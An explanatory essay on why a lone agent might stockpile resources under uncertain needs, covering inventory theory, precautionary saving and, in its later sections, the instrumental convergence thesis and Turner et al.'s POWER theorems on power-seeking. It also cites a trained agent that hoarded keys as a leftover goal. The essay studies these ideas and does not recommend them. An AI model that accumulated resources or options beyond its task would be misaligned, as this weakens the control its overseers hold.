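# Precautionary Stockpiling by Solitary Agents with Uncertain Future Needs

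## A lone agent, its stock and its unknown needs

Precautionary stockpiling means holding extra resources because future needs or supplies are uncertain. Economists study it in warehouse inventories and household savings, and biologists study it in animals that hoard food or put on fat. In the simplest case, a gatherer lives alone in a cabin and collects firewood that nobody else wants. She has time for one last trip to the forest before snow closes the path. She burns ten logs a week. The winter may last ten, twelve or fourteen weeks, and a storm may break the roof or the door. Before she learns any of this, she must decide how much wood to carry home.

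Her *stock* is whatever she holds now and can use later. For other agents, it might be stored food or money. If she knew that the winter would last exactly twelve weeks and that nothing would break, she would bring 120 logs. All of them would be *known-need stock*, the part of a stock that an agent holds for a use it can already foresee. Suppose instead that the three lengths are equally likely and she brings 140 logs. If she knew each winter's length in advance, she would bring 100, 120 or 140 logs, an average of 120. The other twenty are *precautionary stock*, the part that an agent holds only because future needs or supplies are uncertain. On average over many winters, this part would disappear if the agent knew them.

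Whether a log counts as precautionary depends on what the agent knew when she loaded the sledge in autumn. Even if the winter lasts fourteen weeks and she burns all 140 logs, twenty of them were a precaution when she loaded them.

The size of a stock is also a poor guide to how much of it is precautionary. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951), an early paper in inventory theory, begins with a holder who knows future demand exactly. Holding a stock is still worthwhile, because every order carries a fixed handling cost and one large order costs less to handle than many small ones. The holder buys a batch, uses it all and buys again. If delivery takes time, the holder orders earlier, when the remaining stock just covers the wait. A gatherer who burns ten logs a week and needs half a week for a trip would set out with five logs left and return as the last one burned.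 She would then have a large pile, none of it held as a precaution.

Whether a precautionary stock is worth having depends on two costs and a delay. *Shortage cost* is the agent's loss for each unit it needs but lacks. Arrow and colleagues called it a depletion penalty and pointed to the price and poorer performance of emergency substitutes. For example, a gatherer who runs out of firewood may burn her table. Their penalty could also include a fixed sum for any shortage, however small. *Holding cost* is the agent's loss for each unit it holds but does not use, including effort, space and spoilage. *Replacement delay* is the time between seeking a resource and having it. If the gatherer had a reliable forest at her door and no cost per trip, she could fetch each log as she needed it and would have no reason to store any, even without knowing what the winter would bring. The formal argument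 for precaution weighs shortage cost against holding cost when demand is random.

A *rival* is another agent whose gains can reduce what the first agent can obtain or keep. A *solitary agent* lives in a world where no other agent wants, takes or defends the same resources. The gatherer is solitary, and the holder in the 1951 model is effectively solitary too, because Arrow and colleagues excluded bargaining with competitors and let the holder choose only the size of its orders.

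### What the agent may not know

The gatherer is sure that she will burn wood, and is uncertain only about how much, because she doesn't know how long the winter will last.

The timing of a need is a separate uncertainty. She may be certain that the roof will need one repair but not know whether it will be in November or March. The repair takes the same amount of wood either way, but she may have to keep the wood dry for months, and if she has none, the roof may need the repair while the path is closed. Without a replacement delay, this uncertainty would do her no harm.

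She may also not know what kind of thing she will need. A roof takes long beams, a door takes planks, and short split firewood works for neither. She can keep some logs whole so that they can still become any of these. Arrow and colleagues extended their idea of an inventory to include goods that the holder can turn, at a cost, into one or more finished goods once the need arises.

Finally, supply may fail, for example if the forest burns or the snow comes early. An agent whose needs are perfectly predictable can still have a reason to keep a precautionary stock if it cannot count on finding more, so the definition covers supplies as well as needs.

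Animals usually face several of these at once. *Torpor patterns in common hamsters with and without access to food stores* notes that in the wild both the length of the winter and the food available in spring are quite unpredictable, so leftover stores could help a hamster survive and breed. All the hamsters in the study entered torpor, a state of lowered body temperature and energy use, even though they had enough reserves to stay warm. This is consistent with saving for a bad spring, but torpor also lets an animal avoid the danger of leaving its burrow, so precaution about food may not be the only reason.

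An agent that stores more when its supply fluctuates may be responding to the variation itself rather than to uncertainty. Bateson and Pepper (2023), in *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, review experiments in which volunteers ate either six meals every day or an irregular number between three and nine that averaged six. Both schedules provided the same total energy, and the volunteers knew the number and timing of their meals beforehand, so their food supply varied without being uncertain. The irregular schedule still reduced the energy their bodies spent processing food. To show that an agent stores as a precaution, one would therefore have to compare it with an agent that faces the same fluctuations but knows them in advance.

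### Stores, reserves and fields

An agent can prepare by storing what it may need, as the gatherer does with her logs. Many rodents store food. *The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt's Voles (Lasiopodomys brandtii)* lists alternatives to hoarding, including migrating, living off body fat, hibernating and stealing from animals that hoard. Other animals can steal a store kept outside the body. According to *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density*, a study of red squirrels, some hoarders defend one or a few large stores, while others scatter small undefended ones, and spacing stores more widely reduces theft but takes more energy. A solitary agent doesn't need to spend energy preventing theft, but its stored wood still rots.

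A lone agent can also keep reserves in an account or inside itself, as animals do with body fat. Bateson and Pepper defend the insurance hypothesis that vertebrates have evolved to store more fat when access to food becomes unpredictable. Fat has its own holding costs, since a heavier body needs more energy, moves less well and is more prone to injury.

In one nineteen-week experiment they review, researchers removed the food of European starlings for a randomly chosen five hours on five days of each week. By the last week these birds had gained about 2.7 per cent in body weight and had more fat than controls with constant access, although they had eaten slightly less in total. The result supports the hypothesis, but the comparison does not separate the effect of uncertainty from that of shorter and more variable access. Zebra finches do not show the effect.

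Fat can also serve a foreseeable need. *Obesity*, a review of evolutionary explanations of human fatness, distinguishes the idea that fat evolved to protect against unanticipated famines from the idea that it evolved for winter, which comes every year. The review is sceptical of the winter account for humans, but bats, bears and ground squirrels fatten for the lean season. Much of a bear's fat is therefore known-need stock, and only a margin against an unusually long winter would be precautionary.

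Money, like fat, is a general reserve, and it can also cover many kinds of need, but only where the agent can trade it for goods. A gatherer with no trader within reach gains nothing by carrying coins.

Lastly, an agent can hold the capacity to produce more, such as a planted field. Arrow and colleagues similarly counted reserve manpower and stand-by devices as inventories. Unlike a woodpile, a field can meet a need repeatedly, but it is slow, and an unripe crop can't relieve this week's hunger. Anyone who looks for precaution in an artificial agent by counting only what it carries will miss the food in its body, the chest it has filled and the field it has sown.

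### Learning alone, among monsters

Most of these artificial agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes part of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward it collects over time. Designers often divide the task into episodes, which are runs that end when, for example, the character dies or a time limit is reached. The world then resets, and the next run begins independently of the last. A discount factor between zero and one usually makes later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones; at zero, only the next reward counts.

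Holding a log may bring no reward and still have *value*, meaning that it raises the reward the agent can expect later. Stockpiling is precautionary only if this value motivates it. If the designers reward the agent for picking up logs, it may gather them for that reward, regardless of its future needs. If the world resets completely after each episode, wood left over at the end has no value. With very short episodes or steep discounting, even an agent that learns perfectly may have no reason to store anything.

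Two worlds common in this research are Crafter, a small survival game made for testing agents, and Minecraft, the commercial building game. Both contain hostile creatures, but researchers still describe them as single-agent worlds when one learner plays alone. This usage follows a standard definition in the textbook section *1.5 Agent Design Space*, where single-agent reasoning means that the agent assumes either that there are no other agents or that all others are non-purposive parts of nature. *14.1 Multiagent Framework*, from the same textbook, counts an agent as part of nature if it does not act strategically, meaning that it does not choose its actions based on its own goals or utilities. A zombie that follows a fixed script is therefore part of nature.

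Scripted animals and monsters do not count as rivals here, for a technical reason. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that when the other agents do not learn, for instance because they follow a fixed random policy, the environment is Markovian, meaning that the odds of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, by rules that do not change. Ordinary single-agent learning methods then suffice. If the others learn, the rules shift as the agent is learning them, and the guarantees behind those methods fail. Scripted creatures still add to the agent's uncertainty, because they can injure it or cut it off from food. A scripted thief may even put as much pressure on a hoard for a time as one that learns, but its script stays the same as the hoard grows.

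### Why the agent accumulates

On one view, uncertainty about future needs can be enough to make stockpiling worthwhile, even for an agent with no others around it. An agent may do better with a reserve if it cannot foresee what it will need, is worse off when it runs short, and cannot immediately replace what it lacks, provided that the reserve is not too burdensome to maintain.

Others hold that rivals drive accumulation. A solitary agent can leave timber standing until it wants to use it, because nobody else will fell it first. Competitors remove that option, which gives the agent a reason to take timber earlier and take more of it.

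A third position is that known needs and reward rules explain what researchers have observed, with agents collecting wood because a fixed recipe calls for it or because training has rewarded them for collecting it. Someone can hold this position and still accept the argument from unknown needs as theory.

Excess alone doesn't show whether an agent stockpiles because of rivals, unknown needs, or a goal left over from training. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers had trained to open chests with keys. It learned to collect keys as a goal in itself, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. This leftover goal explains why it held more keys than it could use, without any rival or unknown need. Rivalry and uncertainty may also both contribute to stockpiling. Bateson and Pepper report that unpredictable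 food caused larger weight gains in starlings that faced more competition from other starlings, so rivalry may strengthen a response that uncertainty sets off. Comparing more competition with less doesn't show how large the response would be with none.

Whether agents accumulate resources without competitors matters to AI safety researchers because of the instrumental convergence thesis, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The thesis holds that certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to adopt them. If accumulation requires competitors, the concern applies mainly to settings with many agents. Otherwise, an agent trained alone could also learn to accumulate, and keeping rivals out of its training would not prevent this.

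Thorstad objects that the thesis conflates the claim that resources would help an agent reach its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue them. The first does not establish the second, since the agent may have other goals that count against pursuing resources. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) looks for such tendencies in trained language models and also treats the thesis as conditional. Its evidence comes from a judge model's scores of written answers, so it is at best indirect evidence of what an agent would store when storing has a cost.

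Thorstad also stresses that the degree of power-seeking matters, because the argument for catastrophe requires agents that seek enough power to disempower humanity. Precaution only weakly supports that claim. The gatherer who fears a fourteen-week winter has a reason to bring 140 logs, but not a thousand.

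## Why unknown needs can make a stock worth holding

The gatherer will burn the 121st log only if the winter lasts fourteen weeks, which has a one-in-three chance. The log is therefore twice as likely to be left over as to be needed, so it is worth loading if being a log short would be more than twice as bad for her as having one left over. The same is true of every log up to the 140th, so her choice is between 120 and 140. She wouldn't need a 141st log in any winter she thinks possible, so she doesn't load it.

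This calculation involves only the agent holding the stock. Economists have developed the reasoning behind it in two forms, one for inventories and one for household savings, and each requires different assumptions.

### The inventory rule

After dealing with known demand, Arrow and colleagues turned to a single period in which demand is random. The holder knows how likely each level of demand is, but must choose its stock before learning which level will occur. It cannot buy more during the period, and anything left at the end is worthless.

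Suppose that the agent already plans to hold q − 1 units and is considering one more. If the need turns out to be q or more, it will use the extra unit and avoid the shortage cost. Otherwise the unit will be left over and the agent will pay the holding cost. Adding the unit lowers the expected cost as long as

shortage cost × P(need ≥ q) > holding cost × P(need ≤ q − 1),

where P stands for probability. The two probabilities add up to one, so the agent should keep adding units while P(need ≤ q − 1) is below shortage cost / (shortage cost + holding cost). The best stock is therefore the smallest q for which

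P(need ≤ q) ≥ shortage cost / (shortage cost + holding cost).

Economists call the fraction on the right the critical ratio. They call the problem the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models as inventory managers, uses the same ratio and credits the problem to the 1951 paper.

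Arrow and colleagues wrote the condition in other symbols. Without bulk discounts or a fixed penalty for running out, their best stock S* satisfies F(S*) = 1 − (c + b₀)/(a + B), where F(S*) is the probability that demand is at most S*. Buying and carrying one unit costs c + b₀, and supplying one is worth a + B, including the penalty avoided. The holding cost is c + b₀ because the whole cost of a leftover unit is wasted. The shortage cost is a + B − c − b₀ because being one unit short loses a + B but saves the cost of the unit. Putting these costs into the critical ratio gives their formula.

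The table applies the rule to two needs, one of exactly 5 units and one that is equally likely to be any whole number of units from 0 to 10.

| Need | Shortage cost per unit | Holding cost per leftover unit | Critical ratio | Best stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 0 to 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 to 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |

With an uncertain need and costs of 9 and 1, the agent has a 2 in 11 chance of needing the ninth unit. Its expected gain from holding that unit is 18/11, against an expected holding cost of 9/11. The tenth unit has a 1 in 11 chance of being useful, so its expected gain of 9/11 is slightly below its expected holding cost of 10/11, and the agent stops at nine. The average need is 5, so four of the nine units are precautionary stock. Holding these four extra units reduces the expected total cost from about 13.6 to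 about 4.9.

When the shortage and holding costs are equal, the best stock is five, the same as for a known need of five. The agent is still worse off under uncertainty, because it will usually end up with too much or too little, but a larger stock would not help. Uncertainty can reduce the best stock as well as increase it. With a shortage cost of 1 and a holding cost of 4, the best stock is two instead of five.

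It can be best to store nothing for a rare need, even a large one. Suppose that a storm has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the gatherer's roof, that the repair would take 100 logs, and that the roof otherwise needs none. The average need is again 5 logs. If a missing log is 9 times as bad for her as a leftover one, she should store nothing for the roof, because the 95 per cent chance of needing nothing exceeds the critical ratio of 0.9. She should store wood for the repair only if a missing log is more than 19 times as bad as a leftover one, and then she should store all 100 logs.

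Some shortages do that much harm. Arrow and colleagues cite Richard III, who offers his kingdom for a horse. But a severe penalty need not justify an enormous stock. They give figures for the case where running out carries no fixed penalty and demand follows a normal distribution, a bell curve whose width is measured by the standard deviation. A stock two standard deviations above average demand is best when supplying a unit is worth 44 times what it costs to buy and carry one. A third standard deviation is justified only when supplying a unit is worth 740 times that cost.

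Earlier writers had picked an acceptable probability of running out, but Arrow and colleagues derived it from the costs. They recognised that outside commerce these costs are often rough guesses, and suggested checking the guesses against the probability of running out that those guesses imply.

### Replacement delay

The single-period model implicitly assumes that the agent cannot replenish its stock until the period ends, so if it is short when the need arises, it stays short. If it could replace stock instantly at the usual cost, it would have no reason to store anything, like the gatherer with a forest at her door.

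Arrow and colleagues also studied a holder that orders repeatedly and keeps any leftover stock. If its stock is at or below a lower level s at an ordering time, the holder orders enough to bring it up to an upper level S. For simplicity, they assumed that orders arrive immediately. But the holder can order only at fixed times, so if it runs out in between, it has to wait. Their example of this constraint is an island depot that can order only when the mail boat comes.

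They solved one case of this model, in which demand averages one unit per period and larger demands are increasingly rare. For a given difference between S and s, the reordering level s rises with the logarithm of the ratio of the penalty for running out to the cost of carrying a unit. A penalty ten times as large therefore raises s by about 2.3 units, a little over two periods' average demand.

To isolate the role of the delay, suppose the agent watches its stock continuously and can order more at any moment, which inventory textbooks call continuous review. Each delivery takes L weeks. The agent's weekly use has mean μ units and standard deviation σ, and is independent from week to week.

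During a wait of L weeks the agent uses μL units on average. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, adds up over independent weeks, so it is σ²L for the whole wait. The standard deviation is therefore σ√L. To keep the risk of running out acceptably low, the agent should send for more when its stock falls to

μL + z·σ·√L,

where z is the number of standard deviations of protection it wants. With normally distributed use, a z of 1.28 gives a 90 per cent chance of lasting until the delivery. The first term covers the average use during the wait. It matches the level at which Arrow and colleagues had the holder reorder when demand was known. The second term, the safety stock, is there only because use is uncertain.

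The next table gives both terms for a gatherer who burns an average of ten logs a week, with a standard deviation of four, and wants 90 per cent protection.

| Replacement delay | Average use during the wait | Safety stock |
|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks | 160 logs | 20.5 logs |
| 4 weeks | 40 logs | 10.3 logs |
| 1 week | 10 logs | 5.1 logs |
| A quarter of a week | 2.5 logs | 2.6 logs |
| None | 0 | 0 |

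Her weekly use is equally uncertain in every row, but the safety stock falls to zero when the delay does. It would also be zero if σ were zero and the delay stayed the same, though she would still need the logs in the middle column. An agent therefore has a reason to keep a safety stock only if it faces both uncertainty and delay. Because the safety stock depends on the square root of the delay, cutting the delay to a quarter only halves the stock, so even an agent that can get supplies fairly quickly may keep some.

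The delay may also be uncertain. Suppose a gatherer burns exactly ten logs a week, but the length of her trips varies with a standard deviation of half a week. The number of logs she burns while waiting then has a standard deviation of five, so she needs about 6.4 extra logs for 90 per cent protection. Zhao and colleagues include both random delivery times and random demand in one of their test environments.

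How much delay an agent can tolerate depends on how quickly a shortage does harm. An hour without firewood is unpleasant, but if the gatherer falls through the ice, a rope an hour away is useless to her. Some needs are so urgent that even a few minutes' delay is a reason to carry what they require.

The formula also applies when an agent doesn't know what kind of thing it will need. Suppose the gatherer may use wood for the fire, the roof, the door or a sledge, and the amount needed for each varies independently with a standard deviation of four logs over a one-week wait. If she cuts wood for each purpose in advance, she needs four safety stocks of 5.1 logs, or about 20.5 logs. If she leaves the logs whole, the total need has a standard deviation of only eight logs, because a high need for one purpose will often coincide with a low need for another. A shared safety stock of 10.3 logs then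 gives her a 90 per cent chance of not running short overall. Uncertainty about the kind of need therefore favours general-purpose resources, and having them reduces the precautionary stock the agent needs. Theorems about power-seeking go further by also varying the agent's goal, using a measure called POWER.

### Prudence

In the inventory rule, every missing unit does the same harm and the agent cares only about its average loss, so the rule doesn't require aversion to risk. The theory of saving instead derives the harm of a shortage from how an agent values successive units. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, traces the theory's central result to Leland's *Saving and Uncertainty* (1968) and Sandmo's *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (1970).

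Utility measures how well off an agent is with a given amount, and marginal utility is the additional utility from one more unit. If marginal utility falls as the amount grows, the agent is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. For an agent to save more when its future becomes riskier, it needs a further property besides risk aversion.

Suppose an agent receives 15 units today and 15 tomorrow. It has to spend 5 units on a need today, and tomorrow's need will be either 0 or 10, with equal chance. The agent's utility each day is the logarithm of what remains after meeting that day's need. There is no interest, tomorrow counts as much as today, and stored units keep perfectly.

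If the agent knew that tomorrow's need would be 5, it would have 10 units left each day and would save nothing. Now let tomorrow's need be uncertain, and suppose that it still saves nothing. It has 10 units left today, and tomorrow it will have either 15 or 5. With logarithmic utility, the marginal utility of an amount x is 1/x. One more unit is therefore worth 0.1 today, but it will be worth either 1/15 or 1/5 tomorrow, which averages about 0.133. A unit is worth more on average if the agent keeps it until tomorrow, so it should save. It should stop at the amount s that makes the two values equal:

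1/(10 − s) = ½ × 1/(15 + s) + ½ × 1/(5 + s).

Multiplying out gives 2s² + 20s − 25 = 0, so the agent saves about 1.12 units. The average need has not changed, so all 1.12 units are precautionary.

Quadratic utility leads to a different choice. Suppose the agent's utility from an amount x is 20x − x²/2, so its marginal utility is 20 − x. One more unit is worth 10 today and either 5 or 15 tomorrow, with equal probability. Tomorrow's average is also 10, so the agent saves nothing, just as it would with a known need of 5. It is still risk-averse, since it would accept about 8.8 units for certain in place of an equal chance of 5 or 15 units, which average 10. But saving would not reduce the risk, and the risk does not make an extra unit tomorrow more valuable on average. Economists call this certainty equivalence, meaning that the agent chooses as it would if the future were sure to turn out at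 its average.

The quadratic agent's marginal utility is a straight line, so a high need raises the value of a unit exactly as much as a low need reduces it. The logarithmic agent's marginal utility is convex. It rises more and more steeply as the amount shrinks, so a high need raises the value of a unit by more than a low need reduces it. This convexity is called *prudence*, and it makes an agent save more when its future becomes riskier. Kimball chose the word to suggest preparing for uncertainty, whereas risk aversion means disliking uncertainty and wanting to avoid it.

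Kimball measured the strength of prudence by −v‴/v″, where v″ and v‴ are the second and third derivatives of the utility of future consumption. The measure is 2/x for logarithmic utility, where x is future consumption, and zero for quadratic utility. He found that a small risk affects saving about as much as a sure loss equal to prudence times half the variance. In the example, the agent has 11.12 units left tomorrow on average and the variance is 25. It therefore saves as if it were certain to lose tomorrow 2/11.12 × 12.5, or about 2.25 units, and covers half of that loss out of today's supply.

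Many risk-averse agents are probably also prudent. People usually put more money into risky assets as they become richer, which suggests that they become less averse to a risk of a given size. Kimball shows that such an agent must be prudent, and that its prudence must exceed its risk aversion, −v″/v′. An agent with quadratic utility instead becomes more averse to a given risk as it becomes richer. Quadratic utility therefore describes most households poorly, but a designer could still give an artificial agent a quadratic reward.

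Standard utility theory uses a single curve to describe both an agent's dislike of risk and its dislike of uneven consumption over time. *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities* separates the two. If the agent's aversion to a given risk falls as its wealth grows, its motive to save as a precaution is still stronger than its risk aversion, however willing it is to shift consumption between periods.

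Prudence can even outweigh an improvement in the average outlook. *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders* (Light and Perlroth, 2021) studies income that becomes both higher on average and riskier. The higher average is a reason to save less, and the risk is a reason to save more. The paper proves that the risk can have the larger effect if marginal utility is convex enough. The same conflict arises with needs. If the chance that tomorrow's need is 10 falls from 50 to 40 per cent, the average need falls from 5 to 4, but the logarithmic agent still saves about 0.73 units. It stops saving only when that chance falls to 25 per cent and the average need to 2.5.

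An agent trained to maximise its expected total reward is neutral towards risk in the reward itself. It may still be prudent with resources if the reward depends on them nonlinearly, for example because the first few logs keep the gatherer alive and the next few only make her comfortable.

### Risk to the store itself

So far the agent has been able to rely on whatever it stores. Sandmo distinguished risk to income from risk to the savings themselves, starting from two remarks that seem to conflict. The economist Kenneth Boulding expected a man with an uncertain job to save more than a man with a safe one. Alfred Marshall, writing earlier, blamed the lack of thrift in former times on insecurity. Peasants who saw a neighbour lose his savings to someone stronger concluded that they should enjoy what they had while they could. A solitary agent has no rivals to rob it, but rot or fire can still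 destroy its store.

When future income is risky, the stored amount is the only part of tomorrow's resources that the agent can count on. Sandmo compared incomes with the same average but different spreads, such as one of either 10 or 20 units and one of either 9 or 21 units. He proved that the riskier income leads to more saving if the agent becomes less averse to future risks as it shifts consumption from today to tomorrow.

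If the store itself is at risk, the agent has reasons to save both more and less. It needs a larger store to guard against a very bad outcome, but every unit it adds is also exposed. Suppose that three prudent agents each have 20 units today and will receive nothing tomorrow. Without risk, each would store 10 units. If each stored unit will instead turn into either half a unit or one and a half, an agent with logarithmic utility still stores 10, one with marginal utility 1/x² stores about 10.7, and one with marginal utility 1/√x stores about 9.7. Prudence alone is therefore not enough to make an agent store more when the store is at risk.

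In *Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?*, Janiak and Rojas King (2024) similarly find that prudence is not enough to produce precautionary saving when prices are uncertain, and they give logarithmic utility as an example. A solitary agent pays no prices, but it may not know how much good each stored unit will do. Damp or windy weather might double the logs the gatherer must burn for an hour of warmth. If her utility is the logarithm of her hours of warmth, this doubling lowers it by the same amount however many logs she has. An extra log is therefore worth as much to her as before, so she has no reason to store more. A sudden need for ten logs is different, because it lowers her utility much more when her store is small than when it is large.

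The distinction also affects how to interpret data on savings. Self-employed people have more variable incomes than employees and tend to save more. Sandmo warned against treating this as evidence of precaution, because the future income of farmers and business owners may depend on what they save and invest now. The comparison would then test the effect of risk to capital, which the theory does not clearly predict.

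### When accumulation stops

In the inventory problem, the best stock is also the *target stock*, the level at which another unit is no longer worth its cost. In the two-period saving problem, the agent saves only once, but an agent that lives through many periods could save a little in each and accumulate without limit. The theory must therefore include a reason for the agent to stop.

Impatience is the usual explanation for why an agent's stock stops growing. An impatient agent gives less weight to later consumption, so with a secure supply and no interest it would use everything as it arrived. Risk gives it a reason to store, especially when the stock is small and a shortage would be severe. For logarithmic utility, prudence is 2/x at consumption x, so a given risk matters less as a larger stock allows more consumption. The agent therefore adds to its stock until impatience balances the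 wish to prepare, and draws the stock down if it is above that level.

In a simple case, an agent receives one unit of food each month, with a probability p each month that the supply ends forever. The agent lives indefinitely, has logarithmic utility, and can store food without loss. It is impatient, so its monthly discount factor, β, is below one. Once the supply has ended, its best plan is to eat a fraction 1 − β of the remaining food each month.

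When the stock has reached its target k, it neither grows nor shrinks, so the agent eats exactly the one unit it receives. The marginal utility of that unit is 1. If the supply ends next month, the agent will eat (1 − β)k, and marginal utility will be 1/((1 − β)k). Eating a unit now and keeping it are equally good if

1 = β × [(1 − p) + p/((1 − β)k)].

Solving for k gives

k = βp / [(1 − β)(1 − β(1 − p))].

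With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 1 per cent monthly risk, the target is 3.2 months' food. It rises to 9.7 months' food if the risk is 5 per cent and falls to zero if there is no risk.

The discount factor affects the target even more. With the 1 per cent risk, the target rises from about 0.8 months' food at a discount factor of 0.90 to about 50 months' food at 0.99. As the discount factor approaches one, the target grows without limit. In this example, then, the agent chooses to stop adding to its stock only because it is impatient.

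With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that knew when its supply would end would store nothing until about twenty months before that date, then build up about 7.2 months' food. That is more than twice the precautionary target of 3.2 months, but all of it is known-need stock. The two agents are easier to tell apart long before the supply ends, when only the uncertain agent has food stored.

Deaton (1991), in *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, studied a similar agent, a consumer who cannot borrow and whose income varies independently from one period to the next. If such consumers are relatively impatient, they use their assets as a buffer against periods of low income. *Household Saving in LDCs* (less developed countries) contrasts them with patient people, who postpone consumption and build up so many assets that temporary shortfalls are unlikely to trouble them.

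Later work also makes impatience a condition. *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* finds this behaviour among consumers who face substantial income uncertainty and are sufficiently impatient. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) sets out "growth impatience" conditions that guarantee a target for individual consumers or for a population as a whole. These are stricter than the conditions for having a well-defined saving plan, so an agent may have such a plan without having a target.

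Some evidence suggests that households behave this way. Carroll (1992) reports that people say they want to save more, and do save more, when fears of unemployment are high or rising, even after allowing for their expectations of income growth. This fits precaution better than saving for a foreseeable fall in income. However, households are not solitary agents, since the unemployed compete for jobs. The evidence therefore supports the theory's account of uncertainty but does not show that people would respond the same way without rivals.

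Being alone may strengthen the motive to store. Muraviev and Wüthrich (2012), in *Exponential Utility with Non-Negative Consumption*, prove for one common form of utility that investors save more when they cannot insure their future income. *Household Saving in LDCs* adds that people have another reason to save if they may be unable to borrow when they most need to. The gatherer has neither an insurer nor a lender. If she had neighbours who would lend her wood after a storm, she would need a smaller reserve.

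### What the argument requires

The case for precautionary stockpiling by a solitary agent depends on the following conditions, none of which involves a rival.

1. The agent is uncertain about its future needs or supplies at the moment when it has to choose. Changes that it can foresee call only for known-need stock.
2. Replacement is slow compared with the speed at which a shortage does harm.
3. The agent can obtain more than it needs today. A gatherer who burns every log she can carry has nothing to put aside.
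4. Shortages are bad enough compared with leftovers. Under the inventory rule, the critical ratio must be high enough, given the odds, to raise the best stock above the average need. In the saving problem, the agent must be prudent.
5. The stock will do its job when the need comes. It must keep, and it must be the right kind of thing or something the agent can convert in time. If the main risk is to the stock itself or to how much good each unit will do, even a prudent agent may have no reason to hold more.
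6. The agent has no cheaper protection, such as insurance, a loan or a good substitute.
7. The future matters enough to the agent. It must expect to be around when the need arises, and must not discount that time too steeply.
8. The agent knows the odds, or has learned them well enough, and acts on them. Arrow and colleagues assumed a known distribution of demand, but noted that the holder could adjust its two stock levels as it observed more. Both derivations describe the best choice, and whether learning agents find it is a question for experiments.
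9. For accumulation to stop by itself, something must eventually outweigh the value of one more unit. This may be the holding cost, an upper limit on what the agent could possibly need, or impatience combined with a precautionary motive that weakens as the stock grows.

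## What the power-seeking theorems say about a world with one agent

Writers on AI safety reached a similar claim by asking what one could predict about a capable agent without knowing its goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the best-known answer, the instrumental convergence thesis, to papers by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. For example, an agent that wants to fetch coffee and an agent that wants to make paperclips both fail if they are destroyed, and both do better with more money, energy or information.

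The argument that agents would acquire resources applies even to an agent with no rivals. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined an agent that turns the whole planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture. It would take the planet's matter because computers help with proofs, even if nobody else wanted that matter. But the argument is informal and doesn't specify which goals count or how much of a resource an agent would take.

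### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the claim for a Markov decision process, the standard model of the worlds in which reinforcement learners train. The process has finite sets of states and actions, and one agent chooses the actions. Fixed probabilities of what happens next account for the effects of everything else that moves. A resource appears only as part of the state, so being in the cabin with a rope and being there without one are different states.

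A reward function gives each state a number, and it represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible. Turner and colleagues consider many reward functions at once, each with some probability, and ask how well an optimal agent would do on average from a given state. Their measure is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward in state s, V(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can obtain starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front converts a total into an average reward per step, since the discounted weights of all future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ).

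Suppose the gatherer must leave her cabin tomorrow and will stay for good in whichever valley she reaches. She can walk to one valley, and with a rope she could also climb into either of two others. Each valley's payoff per day is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Without the rope, her POWER is the average payoff of a single valley, 1/2. With it, she can choose the best of the three valleys, so her POWER is the average of the highest payoff. The chance that all three payoffs are below x is x³, which makes that average 3/4. The rope therefore raises her average payoff by 1/4, before subtracting anything she gives up to get it.

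The next table shows what happens as she gains access to more valleys.

| Valleys within reach | Average payoff of the best | Gain from the last valley added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/20 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1/30 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 1/110 |

Each extra valley always helps on average, but less than the one before. If the equipment for each one reduced her reward by 0.03 per day, she would stop at five. A preference for more options therefore doesn't imply that an agent will accumulate without limit.

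The rope also loses most of its value if she can always go back for it. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, having the rope would add at most 0.01 to her POWER. As in the inventory problem, holding a resource matters only when getting it later would be slow or impossible.

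### Why more options mean more POWER

The general theorem doesn't assume uniform or independent payoffs. Any three different payoffs, say 1, 0.5 and 0, can be assigned to the three valleys in six ways. In four of these, the best valley needs the rope, so having the rope raises the highest payoff she can get. In the other two, the rope makes no difference.

The argument also covers places that lead to entirely different valleys. Suppose one pass leads to valley A and another leads to valleys B and C. Whenever A has the highest payoff, swapping A's payoff with B's makes the second pass better. Every assignment of payoffs that favours the first pass therefore has a partner that favours the second, so at least as many assignments favour the second pass as the first. Turner and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that if one state's options include a relabelled copy of another's, the first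 state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions. An option here is a policy's whole pattern of future visits, meaning how often it would take the agent to each state, with later visits discounted.

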